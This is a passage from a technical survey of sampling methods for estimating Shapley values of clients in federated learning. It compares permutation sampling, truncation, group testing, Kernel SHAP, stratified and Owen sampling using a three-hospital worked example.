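| 100 | 1,950 | about 189,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

With ten clients, sampling at this precision saves almost no time over exact computation. With twenty, at Wei and colleagues' 94 seconds per model, sampling takes about nine days, while exact computation takes three years. With a hundred, sampling takes seven months. These figures assume equally useful clients, and a client whose contributions vary more needs more sampled orders.

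Liben-Nowell and colleagues bound the relative error when adding a player never lowers a coalition's value and a player's contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. Under these conditions, 4n(n − 1)/ε² sampled orders put every estimate within a fraction ε of the true value with probability at least 3/4. For ten clients and ε = 0.1, this is 36,000 orders. (Their original proof contained an error, and they refer readers to a corrected version in Maleki's 2015 thesis.) They also show that no such guarantee is possible without both conditions, and clients with overlapping data usually violate the second.

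### Truncated Monte Carlo

Ghorbani and Zou's truncated Monte Carlo algorithm avoids some training runs by stopping partway through an order. Once the current coalition's utility is within a chosen tolerance of the full set's, the algorithm gives every remaining client in that order a marginal contribution of zero.

When clients join in the order 3, 2, 1, the utility rises from 0.10 to 0.60 with client 3 and to 0.90 with client 2. The full set scores 0.96. The remaining gain of 0.06 is below the tolerance of 0.07, so the server stops before adding client 1 and credits it with 0 instead of 0.06. The credits in this order add up to 0.80.

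The same thing happens in every order in which client 1 or client 2 joins last. Over all six orders, client 1's score falls from 0.22 to 0.20 and client 2's from 0.32 to 0.30. Client 3's score stays at 0.32 because it adds 0.16 when it joins last. The scores now add to 0.82, and clients 2 and 3 no longer tie. Drawing more orders cannot remove this bias.

Truncation saves no training in this example because the skipped model is the full one, which the federation has already trained. It helps when there are more clients. For example, if the model comes within the tolerance after eight of twenty clients have joined, the server avoids eleven training runs.

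If extra data never lower the utility, the credits skipped in one order add up to less than the tolerance, so the bias lowers no client's score by more than that. But the tolerance has to be small compared with a client's share, not just with the model's accuracy. If a hundred clients share 0.86, the average score is 0.0086, which is less than a tolerance of 0.01. The server can restore the correct total by dividing the missing amount among the skipped clients, but it has to guess how much each deserves.

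Ghorbani and Zou base the tolerance on the noise in the test score. They resample the test set many times with replacement and measure how much one model's score varies. For a model with 96% accuracy and 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation would be about 0.006. They argue that there is no point in estimating a Shapley value more precisely than the utility itself can be measured, and they report that their method greatly reduces computation without significant bias.

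That argument is weaker for clients. Most of their experiments valued single data points, and adding one patient hardly changes a model trained on 900 others, but adding a whole hospital might. The noise in one model's score also overstates the noise in the difference between two models' scores, because both models are scored on the same test cases and much of the luck in choosing those cases cancels out.

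Stopping early lowers the scores of clients with rare data most. Suppose nine of ten hospitals treat the same common diseases. A model trained on data from one of them reaches an accuracy of 0.70, from two 0.88, and from three or more 0.95. Only the tenth hospital has cases of a rare disease, which makes up 1% of the test set. It adds 0.01 to the accuracy of any coalition, so its Shapley value is 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.02, the server stops as soon as three of the nine have joined, so the tenth hospital is credited only if it is among the first three to join. Its expected score is therefore 0.003, while the expected scores of the other nine are unchanged.

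A different utility can prevent this. Under macro F1 with ten classes, a model that never identifies the rare disease scores at least 0.1 below the maximum, so the server would probably keep going until the specialist had joined. (Some federated methods also truncate inside training rounds, where they rebuild coalition models from the clients' updates.)

### When to stop drawing orders

The server can fix the number of orders in advance from one of the bounds, but the bounds usually require far more orders than it can evaluate. Ghorbani and Zou instead keep sampling until the averages settle. This is easy but doesn't measure the remaining error.

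A better rule uses the spread of the credits already drawn. If client i's credits have a sample standard deviation s after m orders, the standard error of its estimate is s/√m, and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) recommends monitoring this variance. It applies the Shapley value to 14 factors in a climate model and plots running estimates with 95% intervals next to exact values from all 16,384 combinations of the factors.

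A federation that pays its clients can judge the interval most easily in money. If the hospitals divide €100,000 in proportion to scores that add up to 0.86, an error of 0.01 in one score shifts about €1,160. They can agree beforehand on the largest error they will tolerate and stop sampling when every interval is narrow enough.

Small samples can make the intervals misleading. Suppose ten hospitals hold identical data, so whichever joins first adds 0.86 and the rest add nothing. Each has a Shapley value of 0.086. After ten random orders, a given hospital has a 35% chance of never having come first. Its credits are then all zero, so their standard deviation is zero and the interval has zero width around zero. Requiring a minimum number of orders makes this less likely. Checking the intervals after every order and stopping the first time they look narrow also makes them look more accurate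 than they are.

### Reversed orders

The server can also get a more accurate estimate from the same number of orders by choosing them well. The simplest way is to follow each random order with its reverse, so that a client that joins early in one joins late in the other. This is a form of antithetic sampling.

For the three hospitals, averaging the order 2, 3, 1 with its reverse gives estimates of 0.23, 0.33 and 0.30. The other two pairs of reversed orders are equally accurate, and no estimate from any pair is more than 0.02 from the true value. The estimates from the two unrelated orders at the start of this section were off by as much as 0.16.

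Mayer and Wüthrich prove that averaging over one order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values if clients interact only in pairs. The overlap between two hospitals' data reduces the credit of whichever joins later. Reversing the order shifts the reduction to the other hospital, so on average each takes half of it, as in the Shapley value. The estimates for the three hospitals are slightly off because the full coalition has a weight of 0.06, which goes entirely to whichever hospital joins last. Averaged over the two orders, the first and last hospitals get 0.03 each and the middle one gets nothing, although its Shapley share is 0.02.

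If ten clients interacted only in pairs, averaging over one joining order and its reverse would give their exact values from just 20 coalitions, fewer than the 56 needed to measure every client and every pair. The server can't know beforehand whether clients interact only in pairs, but it can draw a second order and its reverse. If the values differ from the first set, some interactions involve more than two clients.

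Pairing each sampled order with its reverse can also increase the variance of the estimate. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* shows that the pairing reduces the variance of a player's estimate exactly when the player's contributions in an order and its reverse are negatively correlated. Diminishing returns usually produce this correlation, because a player that joins early in one order and contributes a lot will join late in the reverse and contribute little.

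Pairing each order with its reverse can fail to help when the value depends on a threshold. In Serrano's parliament, the large party is decisive only when it joins third or fourth of six. Reversing an order swaps third and fourth place, so the reversed order always gives the same result and evaluating it adds no information about that party. The same problem could arise in a federation whose buyer pays only above a certain accuracy.

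### Orders spread more evenly

*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of choosing joining orders on six datasets. The players were a model's input features, numbering from 8 to 107, and the use of decision-tree models allowed exact Shapley values to be calculated for reference. Among five existing methods, including plain random orders, reversed pairs had the lowest error on every dataset.

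They then tried to spread the orders more evenly than reversal does. One method represents orders as points on a sphere, with similar orders close together and each order opposite its reverse. It uses directions at right angles to one another, along with their opposites, which gives sets of 18 orders for ten players. On all six datasets, these orthogonal orders did about as well as reversed pairs in small samples and better in larger ones. Sobol sequences, a standard way of filling a space evenly, did worse than reversed pairs on four of the six.

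Another method, kernel herding, picks each new order to be as different as possible from the earlier ones. It did well with 8 and 10 features but worse than reversed pairs with 90 and 107. It took 53 seconds to choose 1,000 orders of ten players, which is slow for feature attribution but less time than Wei and colleagues needed to train one small federated model. The calculation is therefore practical for a federation of ten clients.

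Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of these methods on clients. Eighteen orthogonal orders of ten clients still pass through up to 162 partial coalitions, and the federation has to train a model from scratch for each one.

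## How can one trained model inform several clients' scores at once?

In permutation sampling, each trained model informs the scores of at most two clients. When ten clients join in a random order, the utility of a coalition partway through counts toward the marginal contributions of the client who just joined and the client who joins next. It doesn't inform the scores of the other eight, although several of them may have helped train the model.

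Storing the utilities and reusing them in later orders does not remove this waste. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Efficient Sampling Approaches to Shapley Value Approximation*. To credit every client from the utility of a coalition S, the server would need the utility of every coalition that differs from S by one client. To credit every client from those utilities as well, it would need the utilities of their neighbours, and so on until it had all 2ⁿ.

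The server can also combine the utilities by comparing a coalition's utility with that of the clients outside it, estimating differences between pairs of clients, or fitting a simple additive formula to all the utilities it has. These methods work with any type of model and give the exact Shapley value if the server evaluates every coalition, but they behave differently when it evaluates only a few.

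### Comparing a coalition with the clients left out

Zhang and colleagues define the complementary contribution of a coalition S as U(S) − U(N∖S), its utility minus the utility of everyone else. The Shapley value is an average of these differences:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\ni i} \frac{U(S) - U(N\setminus S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|-1}}$$

The sum runs over the coalitions S that include client i. For each S, this formula subtracts the utility of the clients outside S, whereas the usual one subtracts the utility of S without i. Both formulas contain the same utilities with the same weights, but pair them differently. A coalition of k clients without i has the weight −1/(n·C(n−1, k)), where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the other n − 1 clients. Choosing k of them is the same as choosing the n − 1 − k to leave out, so S without i and the clients outside S have equal weights, and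 swapping them doesn't change the total.

For client 1 in the three-hospital example, the calculation goes by coalition size:

- Alone, client 1 reaches 0.50 against 0.90 for clients 2 and 3, a difference of −0.40.
- With client 2 it reaches 0.80 against 0.60 for client 3, and with client 3 it reaches 0.90 against 0.70 for client 2. Both differences are 0.20.
- The full coalition reaches 0.96 against 0.10 for the untrained model, a difference of 0.86.

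The average over the three sizes is (−0.40 + 0.20 + 0.86)/3 = 0.22, as before.

Every client is on one side or the other of such a comparison, so each comparison counts for all of them. The difference between {1, 2} and {3} is 0.20. Clients 1 and 2 each get +0.20 as a result for coalitions of size two, and client 3 gets −0.20 as a result for coalitions of size one. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a sampling method:

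1. Draw a size j from 1 to n, and then a coalition S of that size, at random.
2. Obtain the utilities of S and of the clients outside it, and subtract.
3. Record the difference for each member of S under size j, and its negative for each other client under size n − j.
4. After m draws, average each client's results within each size, then average over the n sizes.

Each draw of a complementary contribution takes two utility evaluations, so *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) allows the method 10,000 draws within a budget of 20,000 evaluations. With ten clients, training nine models gives each client one marginal contribution under permutation sampling, or about four and a half complementary contributions. The comparison is less favourable to complementary contributions if, as Wei and colleagues argue, marginal contributions vary less.

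Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, assuming that every client has at least one result for every coalition size. With ten clients, a client's result for size one comes only from comparing it alone with the other nine, and each draw has a 1 in 50 chance of being that comparison. On average, it takes about 146 draws until all ten clients have one. One draw in ten also picks the full coalition, whose utility the server already knows. A federation would do better to set that term directly and deliberately train the ten single-client models and their complements, which takes 20 evaluations.

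Two variants spread the draws more carefully. The first collects a few results for every client and size, measures how much they vary, and then uses the remaining draws mostly on the sizes whose results vary most. The second recalculates an error limit for every client and size after each draw and picks the comparison with the largest sum of limits. This choice takes about n² steps, far less than training a model, so Zhang and colleagues recommend the second variant for cross-silo federations. They tested the methods on three textbook games with 51 or 100 players and on a task where the players were single data points for training a classifier, with hundreds of draws or more per player. All versions beat permutation sampling there, but these results may not hold for a federation that can train only thirty models.

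### Group testing

Jia and colleagues adapted group testing for data valuation. Laboratories use group testing to screen for rare infections by mixing several blood samples and testing the mixture, which clears all of them at once if the result is negative. In the data valuation version, each test trains and scores one coalition's model, and the result gives information about every client, whether or not they were in the coalition.

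The method estimates differences between clients first. For two clients i and j,

$$\phi_i-\phi_j = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=0}^{n-2} D_k$$

where $D_k$ is the average of U(S with i) − U(S with j) over all coalitions S of k other clients. The difference therefore depends on what happens when j takes i's place. Replacing client 1 by client 2 raises the utility from 0.50 to 0.70 when they are alone and leaves it at 0.90 when client 3 is present. The average, 0.10, is the difference between their Shapley values. Client 3 is also 0.10 ahead of client 1. Since the three values must add up to 0.86, client 1's is (0.86 − 0.20)/3 = 0.22.

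To estimate all the differences from the same sample, Jia and colleagues draw coalitions from a designed distribution:

1. Draw a size k from 1 to n − 1 with probability (1/Z)(1/k + 1/(n − k)), where Z = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Draw a coalition of that size at random and obtain its utility.
3. After T draws, add up the utilities of the coalitions that contained client i and multiply by Z/T. Call the result A_i. The difference A_i − A_j is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Shapley values.
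4. Find scores that add up to the total gain and whose differences match the estimates to within a set tolerance.

Adding the same constant to every A_i always solves the last step. If the server draws each of the three hospitals' six partial coalitions once, Z is 3 and the A_i are 1.10, 1.20 and 1.20, which add up to 3.50. Subtracting 0.88 from each brings the total to 0.86 and gives scores of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.32.

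### How many evaluations group testing needs

Jia and colleagues compare the methods by the length of the whole vector of errors. For a fixed limit on that length, permutation sampling takes on the order of n² log n utility evaluations, and they put group testing at √n (log n)². Lin and colleagues still list the group testing figure in their 2025 survey.

The figure is too low because of a slip in the last step. The bound contains 1/h(u), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u and u shrinks roughly like 1/√n. For small u, h(u) is about u²/2, so its inverse grows like n. Jia and colleagues replaced h(u) by ln(1 + u), whose inverse grows only like √n. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, give the order as n (log n)². (Jia is an author of both papers.)

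For federated learning, Wang and colleagues use group testing within each training round and give a still smaller figure of (log n)² evaluations for n participating clients, compared with n log n for permutation sampling. They limit the largest error for any client instead of the length of the error vector. Keeping each of the n errors below ε/√n is enough to keep the vector shorter than ε. Because the number of evaluations grows with 1/ε², this stricter limit multiplies the number by n. The federated figure then becomes n (log n)², which agrees with the corrected one.

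Wang and Jia also simplified the algorithm by adding a dummy client with no data. Its Shapley value is zero by the null player axiom, and adding it does not change the other clients' values. The estimated difference between client i's value and the dummy's is therefore client i's score, so the server estimates n differences instead of one for every pair of clients.

Their bounds make it possible to compare the methods in actual numbers. Suppose the error vector should be no longer than it would be if every score were off by 0.05, with probability 95%. The required utility evaluations, if the server reuses none, are roughly:

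| Method | 10 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 48,000 | 660,000 |
| Group testing, original algorithm | 270,000 | 810,000 |
| Group testing with a dummy client | 55,000 | 130,000 |

With ten clients, none of these helps, since there are only 1,024 coalitions. With a hundred clients, the better version of group testing saves a factor of five. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual errors are usually much smaller, but several later studies observed no advantage for group testing in practice.

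Wang and Jia attribute this to two weaknesses of group testing. First, although each utility enters every client's A_i, a coalition helps estimate the difference between clients i and j only if it contains exactly one of them. The share of coalitions that do is 2/Z, which is 35% with ten clients and 19% with a hundred. Second, permutation sampling measures marginal contributions directly, and these are small and vary little, whereas group testing has to recover the same small differences from sums of whole utilities.

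No sampling scheme can avoid this completely. The simplest way to reuse every model for every client would be to score client i by the average utility of the sampled coalitions that include it minus the average utility of those that don't. This estimates the Banzhaf value if every coalition is equally likely to be sampled, and for client 1 it gives 0.79 − 0.575 = 0.215. Wang and Jia cite a proof that no distribution of coalitions makes this method work for the Shapley value.

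The growth rate n (log n)² also holds only for a fixed error, but scores shrink as a federation grows. Tamine and colleagues, who study whole datasets, require an error vector that shrinks faster than log(n)/n, the rate at which one owner's value shrinks. With that requirement, the group-testing bound grows faster than n³.

### Fitting an additive formula to the utilities

Suppose each client simply added a fixed amount to any coalition. The gain of a coalition would be the sum of its members' amounts, and the amounts would be the Shapley values. Real clients overlap, so no set of amounts fits all the coalitions, but one can look for the amounts that fit best. With the right weights, the best fit is exactly the Shapley value:

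$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v(N), \qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

Here v(S) is the gain over the untrained model, as in the axioms. Charnes and colleagues found this connection in 1988. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee used it to build Kernel SHAP, a method for crediting a model's input features for a prediction.

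With three clients, the weight is 1/6 for each single client and for each pair, so the six partial coalitions count equally. The three scores must add up to 0.86, so those of clients 2 and 3 add up to 0.86 − φ₁. Clients 2 and 3 together gain 0.80, which fits exactly when φ₁ is 0.06, client 1's leave-one-out score. Client 1 alone gains 0.40, which fits exactly when φ₁ is 0.40. The best compromise is the midpoint, 0.23, and the midpoints for clients 2 and 3 are both 0.33. The three midpoints add up to 0.89, which is 0.03 too much, so subtracting 0.01 from each gives scores of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.32.

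The sum excludes the empty and full coalitions because the weight formula would divide by zero for them. Their weight is effectively infinite, so the constraint accounts for them. Some software instead gives them a large finite weight, such as a million, according to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024).

### What sampling does to the fit

A server that cannot train every coalition fits the formula to a sample of them. Kernel SHAP draws each coalition with a probability proportional to its weight w, the same distribution that group testing uses. With ten clients, 39% of the draws are single clients or groups of nine, and 7% are groups of five. Each sampled coalition's utility then affects every client's score through the fit.

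The sampled fit is no longer exactly unbiased. It divides a term based on the drawn coalitions' utilities by one based on how often clients appear together in those coalitions, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* reports that the bias disappears as the sample grows and that earlier work found none in practice, even with a modest number of coalitions.

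Covert and Lee (2021) removed the bias by replacing the second quantity with its known average. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* notes that their version performs worse than the biased original. The unbiased formula gives every client A_i plus a shared constant, so it is the same as group testing. The original does better because its fit accounts for which clients were drawn together. If ten clients' gains added up, the fit would find the exact scores from nine suitable coalitions, while group testing would still give noisy scores after a hundred.

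A bad sample can still distort the scores. Suppose hospitals 1 and 2 hold identical data worth 0.80 and hospital 3 holds useless records. If the server trains only the models of {1} and {2}, the fit gives both hospitals 0.80 and hospital 3 a score of −0.80, because the scores must sum to 0.80. Adding the complements {2, 3} and {1, 3} corrects the scores to 0.40, 0.40 and 0. In paired sampling, the server therefore evaluates the complement of every coalition it draws. Covert and Lee found that this improves Kernel SHAP substantially.

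Paired sampling is similar to using a joining order together with its reverse. In Wei and colleagues' example, the four models for {1}, {2, 3}, {2} and {1, 3} give the same scores as the order 2, 3, 1 and its reverse, which pass through the same four coalitions.

### Versions with guarantees

Kernel SHAP was widely used for years before anyone proved how accurate it is for a given sample size. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* proposed a variant, Leverage SHAP, that has such a proof. A leverage score measures how much a single data point can pull a fitted formula towards itself, and statisticians have long known that sampling by leverage gives reliable fits. The server doesn't have to compute scores for all 2ⁿ coalitions, because the paper shows that a coalition's score is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions of its size. The server can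 draw a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probabilities, then draw a coalition of that size at random, and correct for the changed probabilities in the fit. With ten clients, groups of five get 11% of the draws, compared with 7% under Kernel SHAP.

The guarantee concerns the misfit, the weighted sum of squared differences in the formula above. With on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) evaluations, the misfit of the sampled scores exceeds the smallest possible misfit by at most a fraction ε, with probability 1 − δ. If the clients' gains are nearly additive, the smallest misfit is close to zero, so the scores must be nearly exact. The guarantee is weaker when clients overlap, as with the three hospitals, where the smallest misfit is about 10% of the weighted sum of squared gains.

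For ten clients, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two terms are about 53 and 2,000 before any constant factor, so the guarantee is not useful for a small federation. But in the paper's experiments, which credited input features rather than clients, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the standard Kernel SHAP software. Its advantage was largest with few evaluations and noisy utilities, as is usual in a federation.

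Chen and colleagues (2025) later brought both methods into one framework and proved guarantees for the original Kernel SHAP too. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) separates the error into a leading part, which behaves like the error of an ordinary average, and a remainder that comes from the fit. For bounded utilities, on the order of n (log n)⁴ evaluations are enough to control the remainder for Kernel SHAP, and n (log n)² are enough for Leverage SHAP. For a hundred clients, ignoring constants, that is about 45,000 evaluations for Kernel SHAP and 2,100 for Leverage SHAP. The gap may partly reflect the method of proof, since neither number is known to be necessary.

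Regression adjustment combines a fit with unbiased sampling. Because Shapley values are additive, the Shapley values of the utility equal those of any approximation plus those of the remainder, which is the utility minus the approximation. The server fits a formula whose Shapley values it can calculate, such as an additive one or a set of decision trees. It then estimates the Shapley values of the remainder by group testing or another unbiased method, using coalitions left out of the fit. The result is unbiased even if the formula fits poorly, and a good fit leaves smaller numbers to average. In the three-hospital example, the gains of the partial coalitions lie between 0.40 and 0.80, while the remainders after the best additive fit lie between 0.16 and 0.28.

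### Choosing clients in each round

*Federated Learning within Global Energy Budget over Heterogeneous Edge Accelerators* (Banerjee, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2025) applies Kernel SHAP to federated clients. Its system, FedJoule, trains a model on small devices under a limit on total energy and has to choose a few devices for each round. After a round, FedJoule estimates how much each participant contributed, averages these estimates with earlier ones, and uses the averages to choose participants in later rounds.

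For each participant, the system evaluates the participant alone and two other coalitions drawn by the Kernel SHAP weights. Ten participants therefore take 30 evaluations instead of about a thousand. The server builds each coalition's model by averaging the models the devices have already sent, so no evaluation requires new training.

Banerjee and colleagues give the full coalition a weight of 1, while Kernel SHAP in effect gives it an infinite weight. Fitting the three hospitals with a weight of 1 and no separate constraint returns 0.26, 0.36 and 0.36, which add up to 0.99 instead of 0.86. This hardly matters for choosing clients, because all three scores are too high by the same 0.04, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and the system rescales the scores in every round anyway. Hospitals using the scores to divide a payment would have to correct the error. FedJoule reached higher accuracy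 than two other systems for the same energy, but it also controls the devices' power settings, so the result doesn't show how good its Shapley estimates are.

### Scores that no longer add up

Permutation sampling satisfies the efficiency and null player axioms in a sample of any size. The methods that reuse utilities give up at least one of the two:

| Method | Adds up to the total gain in a sample | Useless client always gets zero | Unbiased |
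|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | yes | yes | yes |
| Complementary contributions | no | no | yes, once every size has a result |
| Group testing, scores tied to the total | yes | no | yes, with an equal shift |
| Group testing with a dummy client | no | no | yes |
| Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP | yes | no | nearly, in large samples |

Complementary contributions lose the total when some comparisons turn up more often than others. Suppose the server happens to draw {1} against {2, 3} twice and the other two comparisons of a single hospital with a pair once each. Client 1's estimate is still 0.22, but clients 2 and 3 get 0.331 each, and the sum is 0.882. (With so few clients the server would notice the repeat and discard it, but in a larger federation the imbalance comes from different coalitions and cannot be removed that way.)

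The server can make the estimated scores add up to the total by subtracting the same amount from each, here 0.0074, or by multiplying them all by the same factor, here 0.975. Subtraction never makes the error vector longer, because the true scores also add up to the total and so the correction removes only error that all the clients share. Multiplication can make the error vector longer, and can add large errors when some scores are negative and the sum is close to zero.

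Multiplying leaves a score of zero unchanged, which is attractive if the group includes a free rider. But under complementary contributions, a useless client's score is zero only if large positive and negative terms cancel, and in a small sample they rarely cancel exactly. A hospital with worthless records may therefore receive or owe a little money, whichever repair the others choose.

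## Which coalitions are worth training when only a few can be?

Ten hospitals form 1,024 coalitions, so a federation that can do only about thirty training runs has to leave out 97% of them. With random joining orders, chance determines which ones are trained. A hospital usually adds far more to a small coalition than to a large one, so the server can do better by deciding in advance how many coalitions of each size to train.

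### Sampling each size separately

A client is equally likely to take any of the n places in a joining order, so each coalition size counts equally in its Shapley value. Stratified sampling estimates the client's average marginal contribution at each size separately and then averages the n results. All the coalitions of one size form a stratum. If $a_k$ is client i's average marginal contribution to the coalitions of size k that the server has drawn, the estimate is

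$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{a_0+a_1+\dots+a_{n-1}}{n}$$

Permutation sampling also covers coalition sizes equally, but only on average. In twenty random orders of ten clients, a given hospital has a 12% chance of never joining first, and its estimate then omits its contribution as the first client, which is usually its largest.

O'Brien, El Gamal and Rajagopal (2014), in *Compensating Demand Response Participants Via Their Shapley Values*, work out how much this matters. They wanted to pay electricity customers for cutting their consumption on request. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of a client's marginal contributions at size k. With N draws for that client, the variance of its estimate is

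| How the server spreads the draws | Variance |
|---|---|
| At random over all sizes | (mean of σₖ² + variance of μₖ) / N |
| Equally over the sizes | (mean of σₖ²) / N |
| In proportion to σₖ | (mean of σₖ)² / N |

Spreading the draws equally across coalition sizes removes the variance that comes from differences between sizes. In the three-hospital example, client 2's contribution depends only on how many clients joined before it, so an equal spread removes all of the variance, and one draw from each size gives the client's exact value. For client 1, an equal spread removes about 85% of the variance.

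Neyman allocation, in the last row of the table, puts more draws where contributions vary more, but it requires standard deviations that the server doesn't know in advance. *Estimation of the Shapley Value of a Peer-to-Peer Energy Sharing Game* (2019) describes a two-stage method by Castro and colleagues, which uses some draws to estimate the standard deviation at each coalition size and allocates the rest accordingly. O'Brien and colleagues shift gradually from equal draws to Neyman allocation as their estimates improve. Both approaches suit games with utilities that take little computation. A federation limited to thirty training runs would use most of them on the estimates.

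The alternative is a rule of thumb, and of two published rules, one favours large coalitions and the other small ones. Maleki and colleagues assume that a coalition's worth lies between two multiples of its size, so the range of marginal contributions can grow with the coalition. They therefore make the number of draws for size k proportional to $(k+1)^{2/3}$. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, assume a stable learning algorithm, for which one more data point matters less as the training set grows, and recommend draws proportional to 1/(k + 1). For 100 draws and ten players, the first rule gives 3 draws to the empty coalition and 15 to the coalition of nine, and the second gives 34 and 3. The second rule fits a federation better because accuracy cannot keep rising in proportion to the number of clients. It still needs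 adjusting when there are few clients, because there is only one empty coalition and one coalition of all nine other clients, so a single draw is enough for each.

Wu and colleagues tested their rule on nine datasets with 100 data points as players and a logistic regression as the model. Drawing equally from every coalition size cut the variance 16- to 25-fold compared with permutation sampling. Their rule improved on equal draws by less than threefold, and on credit-card data it did slightly worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from covering every size. The comparison also favors stratified sampling, because their algorithm trains two models for each marginal contribution, while permutation sampling trains about one. With the same number of trained models, the reduction would be about half as large.

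Stratified estimates do not add up to the total gain. O'Brien and colleagues divide the difference among the clients in proportion to the variance of their estimates, so the least certain estimates change most. This is more sensible than an equal correction when some clients' contributions vary much more than others', but it only works for random error.

### Admitting each client with probability q

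In 1972 Guillermo Owen found a way to cover all the sizes without sorting coalitions by size. Admit each of the other clients independently with probability q, and let $e_i(q)$ be client i's expected marginal contribution to the resulting coalition. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the theorem in this form:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 e_i(q)\,dq,\qquad e_i(q)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}q^{|S|}(1-q)^{n-1-|S|}\Big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\Big]$$

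The integral of $q^{|S|}(1-q)^{n-1-|S|}$ from 0 to 1 is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, the weight of S in the Shapley formula. The same weight arises if each client arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1. The order of arrival is then a random joining order, and a client that arrives at moment q finds each of the others already there with probability q.

For client 1 in the example, $e_1(q)$ = 0.40 − 0.40q + 0.06q². It falls from 0.40 at q = 0, the gain when client 1 is alone, to 0.06 at q = 1, the leave-one-out score. The area under the curve is the Shapley value, 0.22. At q = 1/2 all coalitions are equally likely, so $e_1(1/2)$ is the Banzhaf value, 0.215.

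*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) turned the formula into a method called Owen sampling. It steps q from 0 to 1 on an even grid, draws a few coalitions at each level and averages the marginal contributions. A second version runs only up to q = 0.5 and pairs each coalition with its complement. On 15 input features of a credit-card model, with 2,000 samples per method, the mean squared errors in millionths were 0.56 for permutation sampling, 0.32 for Owen sampling and 0.12 for the paired version.

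A coarse grid also biases the estimate. Rozemberczki and colleagues mention one remedy, the trapezoid rule, which gives the two end levels half weight. With the levels 0, 0.5 and 1, this rule gives client 1 a value of 0.2225. *DU-Shapley* (2023) describes another remedy, drawing q at random each time, which makes the estimate unbiased for any number of draws.

### FedOwen

KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues (2025) built the federated system FedOwen around this method in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*. In each round, the server estimates the participants' scores from the models they have sent, without retraining any. It stops adding clients to a coalition once the possible remaining gain falls below a tolerance, much as truncated Monte Carlo does. A client with score $\phi_i$ then gets a weight proportional to $e^{\phi_i}$ in the average, and the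 scores also influence which clients take part next.

To choose the next participants, the server draws clients at random with probability 0.1. Otherwise it gives each client the score

$$s_i = g_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{r_i+1}}$$

where $g_i$ is the client's latest contribution score (or zero if that is below a set floor), t is the round, $r_i$ is the number of times the server has chosen the client, and c is a constant. The second term favours clients that have seldom taken part, though clients below the floor get only a tenth of it. The server subtracts the lowest score from all of them and draws clients with probabilities proportional to the results.

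KhademSohi and colleagues simulated 100 clients, ten per round, on five image datasets with six degrees of imbalance, for 30 settings in total. All the methods used the same selection rule and the same number of utility evaluations. FedOwen's final model was the most accurate in 28 settings, but in 21 of those it beat plain permutation sampling by less than one percentage point, and its largest lead was 4.2 points. Replacing the selection rule with random choice lowered accuracy by 0.75 to 6.9 points, so choosing clients well seems to matter more than the Owen estimator. The researchers measured only the joint model's accuracy and did not compare the scores with exact Shapley values.

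Those scores may be inaccurate because FedOwen used only two levels of q, 0.5 and 1, which leaves out the small coalitions. By the formula, a client's expected score is then the average of its Banzhaf value and its leave-one-out score. The three hospitals would get 0.14, 0.19 and 0.24 instead of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.32, and drawing more coalitions at those levels would not correct this. The published pseudocode differs from the formula in that it credits only the clients admitted to each coalition, one at a time. Without truncation, it would give the hospitals 0.19, 0.27 and 0.26 on average. These errors may do little harm when the server is choosing participants, but they matter if it is dividing money.

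### All the small coalitions and nothing above

Wei and colleagues go further than spreading draws over the sizes and ignore the large coalitions altogether. They call their method importance-pruned stratified sampling (IPSS). Given a budget of γ utility evaluations, it works as follows:

1. Find the largest size k* for which the server can afford every coalition of up to k* clients, and obtain all their utilities.
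2. Spend what is left on coalitions of k* + 1 clients, chosen so that every client appears equally often.
3. Apply the ordinary Shapley formula to the marginal contributions between these coalitions, and leave out all the others.

With ten clients and γ = 32 evaluations, the server evaluates the untrained model and the ten single clients, which leaves 21 evaluations for the 45 pairs. It can use only 20 of them if every client must appear in the same number of pairs, which is four of its nine.

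Wei and colleagues justify the pruning on the grounds that marginal contributions shrink as coalitions grow and that the Shapley formula gives the least weight to each mid-sized coalition. The second reason supports skipping any one mid-sized coalition but not all of them. With ten clients, for example, the coalitions of four others together count as much as the empty coalition. The case for IPSS therefore depends on the shrinking marginal contributions.

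They tested this on FEMNIST with ten clients, and keeping only coalitions of at most two clients gave a relative error below 1%. They call the small coalitions that matter "key combinations".

A simple identity helps to interpret that result. Averaged over the clients, the marginal contributions at size k equal the average utility of coalitions of k + 1 clients minus the average utility of coalitions of k. If the server keeps every coalition of up to K clients, the terms cancel in a chain, and the credits add up to

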